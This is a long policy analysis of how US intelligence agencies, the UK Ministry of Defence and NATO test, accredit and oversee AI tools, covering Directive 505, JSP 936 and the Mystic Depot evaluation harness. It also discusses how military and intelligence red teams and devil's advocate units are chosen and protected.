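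According to ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*, the director must apply the community's AI policies to publicly available models in classified environments "to the greatest extent possible". The community's chief AI officer, or another official chosen by the director, must write testing standards in proportion to risk, including benchmarks for common uses such as translation and object recognition. The chief AI officer must also set standards for secure computing environments where agencies can test models before buying them. This partly fills the gap that Directive 505 left by exempting purchase trials.

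The section sets no deadline for the standards and does not require a model to pass testing before an agency uses it. Its clause on political slant provides only that the new testing provisions do not authorise anyone to tell vendors to alter a model to favour a viewpoint. ETO AGORA's summary describes the clause as a ban on such instructions, which is broader than the text.

### Whether the directive is still in force

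In NSPM-11, the White House rescinded National Security Memorandum 25, the 2024 memorandum whose goals Directive 505 was meant to advance. It also rescinded the memorandum's "associated guidance" but did not list the documents this covers. The intelligence community's web page *AI Ethics* groups the 2024 memorandum's companion framework with several other documents, including interim guidance on acquiring and using foundation models, the large general models on which chatbots run. The rescission almost certainly covers the framework, but it is less clear whether it covers the other documents.

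Directive 505 probably remains in force. Its stated authorities are the National Security Act of 1947, the statute on intelligence AI, and Executive Order 12333, the main presidential order on intelligence activities, so it does not depend legally on the 2024 memorandum. NSPM-11 also directs agency heads to update their existing policies after new guidance appears, which would make little sense if it had already cancelled them all. ODNI still had 505 on its list of directives in mid-July 2026, nearly six weeks after the rescission. The Federation of American Scientists keeps a separate list that notes rescissions, and it did not mark 505 as rescinded that month. These lists are good evidence but not proof, because an agency can be slow to correct a web page.

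The directive's contents are a bigger problem than its legal status, because it requires ODNI's risk framework to include the use restrictions and minimum practices from the 2024 documents, which no longer apply. An agency might keep following the old practices as ODNI policy, or might conclude that it has nothing left to follow. If agencies disagree about which practices apply, the duty to report waivers means little.

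The replacement policy on governing AI in national security systems and a classified annex were due on 3 September 2026, but whether officials have issued either is unconfirmed. Even if the policy becomes public, outside experts will not be able to tell whether the annex adds safeguards or exceptions.

### The officials who do the work

Most of the evaluation falls to the agencies' chief AI officers and their staffs, and at least one large agency was still building its capacity in 2026. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Artificial Intelligence Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEVV) Capability Request for Information* (2026) asked companies for ideas on how to "implement a mature AI TEVV capability" for tools used in analysis, collection, operations and targeting. The agency wanted automated testing that would continue after deployment, on networks from unclassified to top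 secret, and results that senior leaders could understand. Its stated purpose was to speed up the adoption and acceptance of AI. The request suggests that the agency lacked a common testing process, though it may have had competent testers.

By August the DIA had started a 90-day sprint to build an AI platform for the whole agency. According to *Maj. Gen. Robert Kinney on DIA's AI Sprint, MCP Adoption* (Edwards, 2026), the agency's chief AI officer described the sprint and the adoption of the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets models connect to data and other software. Each new connection gives testers more to examine, since a model that summarises safely on its own may behave differently once it can search a database.

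Leaders at the CIA also want to move quickly. Its director, John Ratcliffe, said that no risk-free approach existed and that the agency could not wait for one (DiMolfetta 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*). He is right that no test removes all risk. But the agency can correct course only if someone notices the error, and an analyst who sees only the morning summary won't know what the model left out.

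In September 2026, the Department of Homeland Security, which has its own intelligence elements, gave its chief AI officer the power to waive any requirement of its AI directive, including the list of prohibited uses, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. The officer must consult others and document the reasons, and cannot override law, regulation or government-wide policy. The officer, along with designated intelligence officials, can also approve uses of AI and order the department to retire those that break the rules. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* that experts objected to the waiver power. Directive 505 is stricter on this point, because its waiver clause covers minimum practices and does not mention prohibited uses.

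ODNI's work has also concentrated on adoption. In March 2026 it was writing a policy framework and standards to speed up the use of AI and had created a shared repository of security authorisations, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies' AI adoption* (2026). Agencies that reuse one another's authorisations can avoid repeating a security review, but each would still need to test the tool on its own material. ODNI's director, Jay Clayton, also took over the White House's AI portfolio in October, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*.

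### Accrediting imagery models

In 2024 NGA began a pilot called Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models, a more formal procedure for evaluating models that analyse imagery. GEOINT is short for geospatial intelligence, the study of activity on Earth through imagery and maps. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then the agency's director, said that misidentifying an object could mean the country has to apologise. DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* (2024) reported that he hoped the pilot would lead to common standards across the Defense Department.

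NGA (2024) defined accreditation as an evaluation of how soundly a programme develops and tests its models. A developer would presumably have to submit records of its training data, methods and test results, though DefenseScoop's account of the launch does not list the required documents or name the reviewers. Accreditation in this sense is closer to reviewing a developer's procedures than to retesting its models. It could reveal that a developer had tested a model for identifying launchers on pictures already used to train it, but it would not by itself show how many lorries the model mislabels in a particular district.

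By 2026 NGA was inviting companies to submit their computer-vision models to a 90-day accreditation process. ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* reported that accredited firms could gain an advantage. This possible advantage gives companies a reason to take part and makes the reviewers' independence more important.

NGA has several interests in the result of the accreditation pilot. It produces Maven's computer-vision models, and in 2024 it planned to spend up to about $700 million on labelled images, according to Federal News Network (2024). When NGA appointed Mark Munsell as chief AI officer, it gave him oversight of the pilot while he continued to run its data and digital innovation directorate. The staff's knowledge of imagery is a good reason to let them write the standards, but an outside team would be better placed to apply them to NGA's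 own models.

### Mystic Depot

In March 2026 ODNI and the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's Silicon Valley office for commercial technology, asked companies to build a shared set of benchmarks and an evaluation harness under the name Mystic Depot. An evaluation harness is software that gives tasks to a model, records its answers and scores them. With a shared harness, the DIA and the CIA could give two rival models the same messages under the same conditions and compare the results.

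DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an 'evaluation harness'* lists the parts that the Pentagon and intelligence agencies requested: a connection to the model, an engine to run the tests, a scoring system, a reporting layer, and a monitor that automatically takes in and evaluates new models. The harness must work on unclassified systems, in classified clouds and on air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection. It must also simulate poor communications and run automated attacks, including hostile prompts. Automation would help testers keep up with the Pentagon's 30-day target for new models, but only if someone has already written good tests.

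The benchmarks have to cover unclassified, secret and top-secret work. Executive Gov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals* reports that companies must also break each mission into measurable tasks, define the scoring, use openly available models as baselines and make the tests hard to game. A vendor that obtains the test questions can train its model to answer them without improving it at anything else. Classification lets the government keep real intelligence tasks from vendors more easily than a university can protect a public test.

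Mystic Depot would also test whether teams of humans and AI achieve better results than either can alone, according to the notice described in *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026). Suppose that 100 of the night's intercepted messages matter. Analysts working alone find 80 and the model alone finds 85, but analysts using the model find only 82, because they wrongly dismiss some messages it flagged and rarely open the ones it left out. A test of the model alone would suggest a gain of five messages, but the agency would gain only two. Experts would also assess workload and ease of use, since a small gain might not be worth an extra hour of checking.

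The notice requires a system that gives "no systemic advantage to particular architectures or vendors". The winning company could still have a stake in the outcome if it or a partner sells models, so the government would need to check the harness and its scoring rules as well as the models. Mystic Depot could supply some of the benchmarks that section 6603 requires, but the agencies would still decide who runs the tests, what score to accept, and who can stop a tool that falls short. Companies had until 24 March to respond, and it is unconfirmed whether the Defense Innovation Unit has since awarded a contract.

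## How Britain and NATO organise evaluation

The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually known as JSP 936, sets the rules for nearly all British military AI, from the launcher-marking tool to a language model for personnel work. It exempts search engines, predictive text and low-risk uses of office tools such as Microsoft's Copilot. Each large defence organisation is responsible for assuring its own systems. Outside experts can advise the ministry but cannot approve or reject a system.

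### Who answers for a British system

The Army, the Navy and the Ministry of Defence's other large organisations must each appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who must ensure that every AI project in the organisation has appropriate assurance. Managers must also identify who is responsible for particular parts of the work, such as the correctness of the training data. When a tool passes from one organisation to another, the receiving officer must understand and accept the risk of using it. UK Defence Journal (2025), citing the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), reported that every major organisation had appointed its officer.

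Each year the organisation's executive board must send a statement of ethical assurance to the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants. The board must base this statement on evidence that an auditor could check, but JSP 936 does not name an auditor or require the ministry to publish the statements. The second permanent secretary also handles the riskiest cases. Each use of AI gets a rating for the likelihood and impact of ethical harm, and the rating determines who must approve it:

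| Ethical risk that remains after safeguards | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent secretary, or ministers by exception |
| Major | A ministry-wide body, such as the committees that approve military requirements and investments |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation itself, which can delegate the decision |

The rating is based on the safeguards being "in place and working as intended". Without checks, the launcher tool might rate as critical, because a mislabelled lorry could lead to a strike on its driver. The project team might lower the rating to moderate by requiring an analyst to confirm every box, and the decision would then stay inside the Army. But if tired analysts confirm boxes without looking at the video, the case should have gone to the second permanent secretary. The team therefore needs to test the analysts as well as the software before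 it relies on the lower rating.

JSP 936 singles out AI used in weapons effects and novel or contentious uses. The ministry's Defence AI and Autonomy Unit sets policy on AI ethics, and teams must refer such projects to it "where the level of ethical risk warrants top-level departmental ownership". This could mean that teams must refer every weapons project, or only those with a high rating. On the second reading, the launcher team would also not have to refer its project, because its rating was moderate.

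The British rules are firmer than the American ones about stopping a bad system. If a system in use behaves outside acceptable bounds, the ministry must take it out of service until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it. If a project cannot provide adequate assurance and the resulting risk is too great, the ministry must not adopt AI for that job. Section 1533 of the US defence act contains no such requirement. However, people inside the British ministry still make these decisions, and some of them will have wanted the tool.

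### What evidence a project must hold

A project team begins by defining the conditions in which the system is meant to work. For the launcher tool, these might include the types of road, the weather and the camera. The team then sets performance targets and must show that the tool meets them, with more confidence where failure would do more harm. Testers must try the tool at the edges of those conditions and show that it behaves safely beyond them. After an update, they must test both old and new behaviours, because retraining can make a model lose an ability.

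JSP 936 also requires three separate sets of data. Developers train the model on the first and use the second to judge when it has learned enough. A separate verification team uses the third to check the result. This makes it harder for developers to pass by tuning the model to the test, but it doesn't guarantee that the test pictures are realistic. If all three sets come from one collection that is half launchers and half lorries, the third will have the same unrealistic mix as the other two. The rules recommend collecting verification data separately where possible, which would help if the pictures came from real roads.

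When AI replaces a person or an older system, the team must consider whether the existing performance targets are still acceptable. The team may argue that the new tool carries no more risk than what it replaces, but if the tool replaces people, that argument needs a baseline of human performance.

Much of the independence in these rules is optional. JSP 936 uses "must" for requirements and "should" for recommended practice. Large projects, and those with significant ethical risk, "should" have an ethics manager and an independent means of ethics assurance. The ethics manager can also hold another job, such as safety manager, if they show enough competence and independence. The separate verification team could work for the same company as the developers. When the ministry's own staff lack the necessary skills, outside organisations must help, but their role is to supervise and teach rather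 than to audit.

Projects can also depart from the requirements. The cover note describes JSP 936 as "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many supporting tools were still in development in November 2024. A team that cannot comply must assess and manage the added risk. Systems already in service need only follow the rules as far as possible. This flexibility is sensible for an old logistics program, but it could let a targeting tool stay in use without the evidence a new one would need.

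Outsiders can read the requirements but not all the methods for applying them. *Supporting Resources*, a page that accompanies a training tool for defence project teams, describes the ministry's ethical risk assessment toolkit as unavailable to the general public. The Defence AI Centre, which gives projects technical guidance, has published a handbook for practitioners. The law firm Burges Salmon considers the handbook an important indication of how the ministry expects suppliers to design AI and provide evidence about it.

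Pressure for speed has grown in Britain as well. In June 2026 the government launched the Rapid AI Delivery taskforce, which reports to the Chief of the Defence Staff, the head of the armed forces. It will start with tools for processing intelligence and planning operations. The taskforce has "exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls", according to the UK Government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline*. Whether any of those exemptions apply to JSP 936 is unconfirmed. If they do, the taskforce could skip British checks, much as the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board can waive American ones.

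### Skills and the defence laboratory

Without the skills to question a supplier's test results, a senior officer can do little except pass them on. In 2024 the ministry acknowledged in JSP 936 that it had no set competency profiles for AI-specific jobs. A sub-committee of the Commons Defence Committee was already examining skills, and its witnesses included the minister for defence procurement and executives from Palantir and Faculty AI, a British contractor, according to the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Formal Minutes of the Defence Sub-Committee in Session 2023−24* (2024). The committee concluded in its January 2025 report that Britain's defence AI sector was underdeveloped and that the ministry had to improve its AI skills, data and digital infrastructure.

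The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the ministry's research body, is one source of those skills. It collaborated on the training tool for project teams, and its AI and human-factors specialists attended the ethics panel's meeting, as the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 27 September 2024* (2024) record. Human-factors specialists study how people work with machines, so they could help find out whether analysts really check the launcher tool's boxes.

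But the laboratory is also close to the development of military AI. Steven Meers, who leads technical strategy for its AI and data science work, was also head of research and experimentation at the Defence AI Centre, according to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 19 February 2025* (2025). JSP 936 does not require Dstl to test each system or give it a veto. Dstl's scientists could provide a strong second opinion on a contractor's tool, but their opinion would be less independent on a tool they had helped design.

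### The ethics panel

The Ministry of Defence set up its AI Ethics Advisory Panel in 2021 to bring in outside advice and challenge. According to the ministry's web page on the panel, it has no decision-making authority and is not a formal part of the ministry's governance. Its members helped develop the five ethical principles behind JSP 936, but they could not order a test of the launcher tool or stop the Army from using it.

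The ministry convenes the panel, and it is unconfirmed whether members must go through an open competition. Attendees at the December 2025 meeting included an engineer from BAE Systems, Britain's largest arms company; Richard Moyes, who runs Article 36, a group that campaigns for limits on weapons; and Mariarosaria Taddeo, an Oxford ethicist whom the minutes also list as an ethics fellow of Dstl. The group therefore included at least one established critic of military technology, as well as people with professional ties to the ministry or its suppliers.

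The public record shows members discussing policy rather than examining live systems. Taddeo told a House of Lords committee in 2023 that members had so far only received and commented on drafts, as reported in Drone Wars UK's *MoD’s AI ethics panel expert tells Lord’s Committee*. She called the panel a good effort but said that "more should be done". In May 2024 the Army and the Submarine Delivery Agency, which buys and maintains submarines, briefed members on how they were applying JSP 936, according to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024). The briefings brought the panel closer to practice, but its information still came from the organisations under discussion.

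At the December 2025 meeting, members discussed an update to the ministry's AI policy and heard Alex Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute present on targeting aids. They warned that AI tools used long before a targeting decision can influence it without anyone noticing. They also suggested that commanders might need to track where several systems had shaped a series of smaller decisions, and how people had checked each one. For the launcher tool, such a record could show an evaluator that an analyst trusted a box because another AI system had already marked the area as hostile.

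Members also asked for more frequent meetings, according to the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025). The panel meets several times a year according to the ministry's web page, but in 2025 it met only in February and December. The second permanent secretary used to chair it, which gave members direct access to the official who approves the riskiest systems. By December the ministry's chief scientific adviser was standing in for another director, and officials had yet to confirm a future chair.

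The panel became more open over time. In August 2023 the Ministry of Defence was still refusing to publish the panel's minutes and terms of membership, and Drone Wars UK's *Military AI* (2023) published papers that the campaign group had obtained through a freedom of information request. The ministry's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2023) for September show that officials told members they wanted to publish minutes proactively. The later minutes are much easier to follow than the published version of the April 2023 minutes, from which censors removed whole passages and even the name of a draft under discussion.

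The panel may no longer exist. According to Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* (2026), the ministry has replaced it with an AI Expert Advisory Group. Drone Wars UK, which opposes military AI, sees the change as a move away from ethics, but the new name alone does not prove that. The group's remit matters more, and it is unconfirmed whether its members can examine systems or will publish minutes. Drone Wars UK also lists 26 British military AI programmes and reports that the ministry refused to give details of three, so outsiders don't always know what an advisory group might be missing.

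### Assuring what the security agencies buy

JSP 936 does not bind MI5, MI6 or GCHQ, Britain's main civilian intelligence agencies, because they are outside the Ministry of Defence. Judicial commissioners oversee their surveillance powers, but the AI models they buy also need testing to establish whether they work. Rosamund Powell and Marion Oswald of the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, proposed a method for this in *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security* (2024).

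The proposal centres on a "system card", a structured document in which the supplier describes the system's legal position, supply chain, performance, security and ethical risks. Contract terms oblige the supplier to provide this information, and agency staff check it against what they need. For a tool that summarises intercepted messages, the agency could find out which languages the supplier tested and whether another company's model does the summarising.

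A card is still the supplier's account of its own product. If the supplier tested the tool only on formal news reports, the card's score might be accurate but of little use for predicting how well the tool handles slang in text messages. To test that, the agency would need the right to run its own messages through the model and staff who could interpret the results. It would also need a new card whenever the supplier changed the model. The maker of a popular language model might refuse these terms, and the agency would then have to buy from someone else or accept less evidence.

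Powell and Oswald recommended that the agencies and their suppliers try the method. It is unconfirmed whether any agency has adopted it. The military rules in JSP 936 also cover suppliers, requiring the same level of confidence in purchased AI as in the ministry's own. The ministry's teams must also establish and document where all training and test data came from, which is hard to do for a general language model trained on much of the web.

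### NATO's review board and its version of Maven

NATO's members agreed in October 2022 to create a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to help them apply NATO's principles for responsible use of AI. Member states nominate the people who sit on it. The board first met in February 2023 and began work on a certification standard that companies and public bodies could use to check their projects. NATO expected the standard to be ready by the end of that year, but in November 2024 the Ministry of Defence wrote that the board was still developing it, along with advice on managing risk. It is unconfirmed whether the board has since finished.

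A shared standard could save work. If the British Army had already tested the launcher tool properly, a Dutch unit could review the evidence and concentrate on what differed in its own use, such as its cameras. But allies would rely on a certificate only if they trusted the issuer. The board is a forum for governments and does not run a test range, so member states or companies would have to do the testing.

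In March 2025, NATO bought its own version of the Maven Smart System from Palantir without waiting for a long evaluation. The system is for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations. NATO's announcement emphasised that the purchase was completed only six months after the requirement was set out. NATO published no error rates or test results with the announcement, and it is unconfirmed whether the review board examined the system before the purchase.

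NATO may have run classified tests, or relied on American forces' years of experience with Maven. That experience would be useful evidence that the software runs and that staff can learn it, but weaker evidence about how well the system works with other allies' sensors and reports. Before British forces use AI developed abroad, JSP 936 requires the responsible senior officer to be satisfied that it meets British policy and to have a statement of ethical assurance for it, so British officers could not rely on NATO's decision alone.

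## How internal critics are chosen and protected

A senior British officer can withdraw a faulty targeting tool only if someone reports the fault, and that person may have to contradict a commander who likes the tool. Armed forces and intelligence agencies have recruited people to disagree with them since the 1970s. Most of these critics were red teams in the older military sense, challenging plans and judgements about the enemy rather than software. Their experience is relevant to AI because a tester who finds that a tool mislabels lorries may also have to contradict a superior.

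### Israel's devil's advocates

The Agranat Commission investigated Israel's failure to anticipate the Egyptian and Syrian attack of October 1973. The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later* recounts that, on the commission's recommendation, the army set up a unit to argue against the assessments of its own intelligence officers. The unit, part of the military intelligence directorate, Aman, is known in Israel as Ipcha Mistabra, a phrase for the opposite view. English accounts usually call it the Devil's Advocate Unit.

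David Sternberg, David Siman-Tov and Doron Matza drew on internal documents for their 2023 book about the unit of internal critics in Aman, Israel's military intelligence directorate. Kobi Michael reviews the book in *Intelligence Supervision*, published by the Institute for National Security Studies in Tel Aviv. The head of Aman wrote the book's introduction and gave the three a prize, so their account is sympathetic. They still describe a job that gets harder the longer someone does it. The critics' task is to unsettle Aman's researchers, which strains relations. The critics can then lose touch with the working-level discussions where assessments take shape and miss details, which gives researchers a fair reason to dismiss them. The book recommends a middle course between confrontation and dialogue.

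They also find that the unit works best when the head of Aman trusts the person running it. Its standing rose and fell over five decades as the heads of Aman changed, so a new head could weaken it without abolishing it. One head, Tamir Hayman, decided to make it a civilian body. A civilian critic doesn't need the next military promotion, but still depends on Aman for a job and access to secrets. Attempts to set up similar units in Mossad and Shin Bet, Israel's foreign and domestic intelligence services, failed. It is unconfirmed how long members of the Aman unit usually stay, what training they receive and how they fare afterwards.

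### Four warnings in September 2023

Shortly before Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, the head of the Israeli military's devil's advocate unit challenged the accepted view that Hamas wanted quiet in Gaza. He did so four times in seven days, according to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, which relays a report by Israel's Channel 12. He sent out written notes on 21 and 26 September, spoke at an annual intelligence assessment session on the 26th, and spoke the next day at a weekly debate before the head of military intelligence. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations and the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival, was recovering.

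These details come from a letter that the officer wrote on 3 December, when he had a strong motive to show that he had done his job. But he said that both notes went to all the decision-makers in the army and the government, which means that many people could have contradicted a false account.

The warning changed nothing partly because of its content. As reported, it concerned Hamas's intentions and gave no date, place or method, so a commander could have agreed with it and still not known what to do differently on the border. Other people had that kind of detail. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024), a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, quotes a sergeant who told senior intelligence officers that Hamas had already practised its plan for an attack. A lieutenant colonel replied to the sergeant's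 warnings, "It sounds imaginary to me." Border sentries had also raised the alarm.

The sergeant had evidence of what Hamas could do, and the unit's head had an argument about why it might act. The evidence and the argument together would have made a stronger case than either alone. But Hanauer and Connell found that Aman relied on informal channels, which limited how far information travelled up the chain of command. Whether the two knew of each other's warnings is unconfirmed.

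Israel's leaders were also convinced that Hamas was content to govern Gaza and too weak to launch a large attack, and they had moved intelligence resources to other threats. Hanauer and Connell blame these leaders more than the analysts, and add that Aman's rigid hierarchy led officials to stifle dissent, especially from women. Stein (2024) also attributes the surprise partly to leaders' worldviews and the political priorities that followed from them. If that is right, a better devil's advocate inside Aman would not have been enough to prevent the surprise.

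A leader can also discount critics because disagreement is their job. The unit was supposed to argue against the prevailing view, so its dissent was weaker evidence than the same argument from an officer on the Gaza desk who had changed her mind. The number of the unit's other challenges that proved wrong is unconfirmed, which makes it hard to judge how much attention the September notes deserved when they arrived.

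Sternberg and his co-authors would judge the unit by whether it makes researchers compete over how to interpret the evidence, rather than by whether its forecasts come true. The September warnings seem to have failed that test too, because the belief that Hamas was deterred persisted after them. The Cipher Brief concludes that Israeli intelligence had no effective process for questioning assumptions, even though it had a unit for that purpose.

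Complaints continued after the attack. Ynetnews' *Israeli intelligence reservists allege IDF stuck in pre-October 7 mindset, demand accountability* describes a letter in which dozens of active reservists, some of them lieutenant colonels, told the state comptroller that military intelligence was still silencing dissent. Previous inquiries had led to only partial reform, which Roll attributes to institutional resistance and a lack of resolve among senior politicians in *Who Should Provide Strategic Warning to Israel?*

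### The CIA's Red Cell

The 1973 war also prompted William Colby, then director of the CIA, to propose a formal devil's advocate for the US intelligence agencies. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War*, an article on the CIA's website, reports that officials never created a unit or wrote a procedure. CIA director George Tenet created the Red Cell, a group of internal critics, the day after the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to Clement in *The Early Years of Intel Integration*.

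Tenet chose the Red Cell's members for their temperament. A former member says in WORLD's *Red Cell insider* that Tenet wanted the building's "loose cannons" in one room and told them to make the other analysts nervous. Most came from the CIA's own analytical branch, so they already had clearances and knew how their colleagues reasoned. The cell worked only on terrorism for about a year before Tenet extended its remit to everything the agency studied. The former member stayed for three years and found the work liberating.

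Tenet's instruction also protected the Red Cell's members, since it is awkward to punish analysts for annoying people when the director has ordered them to do it. An account of the founding reproduced on the blog Isegoria describes the cell as a semi-independent unit within the agency. But directors leave and postings end, and a former member may then need a job from a manager whose work he criticised. It is unconfirmed whether time in the Red Cell helped or harmed later careers.

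Tenet asked the cell for possibilities that nobody else wanted to present to him, which is a different job from rebutting an assessment. Such ideas take little effort to produce and can help planners consider more possibilities. They are also easy to ignore, because the cell can describe a possible attack without claiming that it is likely.

### A school and a handbook

The US Army opened a school to train critics, the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies, at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas. According to Coffee or Die Magazine, which covers military affairs, a Pentagon team had found that groupthink and rigid preconceptions were slowing commanders' response to insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan. The magazine dates the school to 2004, while the U.S. Army (2014) gives 2006. Red Team Thinking, a company that teaches similar methods, says the Army chose the dull name to hide the school's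 purpose from adversaries.

The teachers came from the Army, the Marine Corps and special operations forces. Students came from the Army, the other services, government agencies and allied forces. The Army's Training and Doctrine Command (TRADOC), which ran the school, lists the core subjects as applied critical thinking, cultural empathy, self-awareness and reflection, and ways to reduce groupthink. None of these is technical, so a graduate would have learned to ask why everyone in a headquarters believed the launcher tool's boxes, but not how to measure the tool's error rate.

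In 2020, as the services turned from counter-insurgency towards Russia and China, the Army moved to end the school's funding and spend its $2.5 million budget on other priorities. The saving was small compared with the $20 million a year that the Pentagon awarded a Texas university at about the same time for research on hypersonic weapons. Steven Bucci, a former special forces officer, called the decision shortsighted. The date of the school's last course is unconfirmed. The school had been a subordinate unit within a training command, which may have left it without a senior official who would object to its closure.

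The first part of the British Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2010) is for anyone who has to solve problems or make decisions, and the second is for organisations considering a permanent or temporary red team. According to the ministry's *New Red Teaming Handbook published*, the third edition teaches quick techniques for use under time pressure and slower ones for complex problems. It was still in circulation in April 2026, when Wired-Gov's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2026) recommended it to all government departments.

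A staff officer could use these techniques to question a strike plan that relies on the launcher tool, but she would still need protection from the commander who wrote the plan, which the techniques cannot provide. Modern Civil Service's *Skills* (2023) describes the ministry's Office of Net Assessment and Challenge as giving independent advice to the defence secretary, so the office is better placed to question such a plan. How the office selects its staff and how long they stay are unconfirmed.

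### Why organisations ignore their red teams

A task force of Defense Science Board members, who are outside advisers to the US secretary of defense, wrote *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003). In a covering memorandum, the board's chairman, William Schneider, called the Pentagon's record with red teams "mixed at best". Task force members who had served on red teams said they had rarely received a clear statement of their objective.

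According to the task force, the main difficulty is balancing independence against contact. The organisation can "capture" a red team that works closely with it, and some teams give up their own independence by trying to guess what the sponsor wants to hear. A team with too little contact becomes one more outside critic, and may not understand the programme well enough to help. A team can also lose decision-makers' confidence by leaking its findings, which matters for any auditor who hopes to publish.

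Millennium Challenge, a 2002 US military exercise, shows how an organisation can have a red team and learn little from it. The organisers presented it as an experiment in which the force playing the enemy would have some freedom to act. The officer commanding that force later raised concerns, and the task force concluded that the organisers had orchestrated events in a way that ruled out free play. Staff from Joint Forces Command, which ran the exercise, told the task force that red teams needed to start earlier, before people had staked money and careers on an idea.

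The Navy's programme for protecting its nuclear-armed submarines was much more successful. Since the early 1970s its red team had looked for ways an enemy might find or threaten the submarines. Its members had stable funding and access to the details of the submarine programme, and they reported to a senior official outside the programme's management who could order corrections. The task force calls this kind of backing "top cover". In *Red Team*, a Council on Foreign Relations talk introducing his 2015 book on red teams, Micah Zenko likewise holds that a red team needs the boss's support.

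The Defense Science Board gave less advice on careers. It expected most red-team members to serve temporarily and suggested choosing some for their potential to develop. It also recommended that successful red-teamers teach at military colleges, which would at least have shown younger officers that criticism need not end a career. Red-team members often told the board's task force that the work was the best training they had ever had, but that does not show that promotion boards agreed. The task force's advice is informed judgement based on input from programme officials and its own members' experience, not on a controlled comparison.

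### Assigned and sincere disagreement

Psychologists and management researchers have tested whether it helps to give someone the job of disagreeing. In devil's advocacy, one person argues against a proposal, and in dialectical inquiry that person also offers a counter-proposal. Charles Schwenk pooled the research on devil's advocacy in 1990 and, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who did not. Valacich and Schwenk report in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* that in past research both techniques also improved group performance, compared with relying on expert advice without conflict.

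Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist, doubts that playing a dissenter can replace real dissent. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), she argues that people turn to "pretend dissent" because they want the fresh thinking that disagreement brings without the conflict and dislike that come with it. In 2001 she and her colleagues found that sincere dissenters prompted more and better ideas than assigned devil's advocates. De Dreu and Weingart cite a 2002 experiment by Schulz-Hardt, Mayer and Frey in which teams made better decisions when their members had disagreed before the discussion began.

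These findings are compatible because Schwenk compared an assigned critic with no critic, while Nemeth compared an assigned critic with a sincere one. Together they suggest that an assigned critic is better than none and that a sincere one is better still. The Red Cell came closer to having sincere critics by gathering people who already thought differently. An officer who receives the role with his next posting may believe what he argues, but his readers can't easily tell whether he does.

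Professional units differ from these experiments in ways that probably weaken the effect. Some experiments did recruit professionals. *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) studied fast-rising middle managers who did strategic planning, but it was still a laboratory study. A critic in an experiment can irritate the group and then leave, while a critic in Aman has to work with the same researchers the following week. In these experiments the people who hear the criticism also make the decision, whereas in September 2023 the decisions belonged to generals and ministers with other priorities.

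*Uncovering hidden profiles* notes that teams often fail to bring out information that only one member holds. In an intelligence agency, secrecy rules may also forbid that member to share it, so a devil's advocate could ask the right question and get no answer from the only person in the room who knows.

The experiments therefore support asking someone to argue against a plan early, preferably someone who already doubts it. They don't show how much this would improve an intelligence agency's decisions, and they offer little help with superiors who hear the dissent and reject it.

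### Insiders and outsiders

Insiders know where a programme is weak, but they may hesitate to criticise people who will later appraise their work. The Defense Science Board gave the example of an engineer on a red team who must challenge the chief engineer, for whom he has worked and will work again. It wanted the sponsoring executive to push other senior managers to allow dissent, because people in hierarchies don't naturally allow it. That would protect the engineer for as long as the executive stayed in post.

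Outsiders have less to fear from criticising a programme, but they often have less information about it. One American missile-defence programme asked small groups of young officers and civil servants, most of them recent engineering graduates, to invent ways to beat the defences using commercial equipment and no classified information about those defences. They completed more than a dozen projects and often built what they had designed, and several of their devices worked in flight tests. The task force still could not tell whether the programme had much influence on missile defence. Another team, made up entirely of British citizens, worked from unclassified American sources and foreign ones and had no direct contact with the American developers. Teams like these can show what an enemy might work out unaided, but they can't check the developers' own test records.

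Outsiders can be given access to intelligence data. In the 1990s Congress created a commission on the ballistic missile threat, chaired by the former defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld. Its members examined the same data as the intelligence agencies and reached different conclusions. The task force thought that the commission had perhaps affected the management of missile defence more than any other external red team, though this influence doesn't prove that the commission was right. The agencies could not dismiss it as uninformed and had no power to disband it.

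For the launcher tool, a mixed team of analysts who have used it and outsiders with security clearances would make sense. The analysts could explain which errors matter, and the outsiders could report findings that the analysts would be reluctant to sign. The team would need to report to someone who is not responsible for Maven, and someone other than the tool's sponsor would need to decide the analysts' next postings. These arrangements would not guarantee that a commander acts on the findings, but they would make the findings harder to suppress.

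### When the critic examines an AI tool

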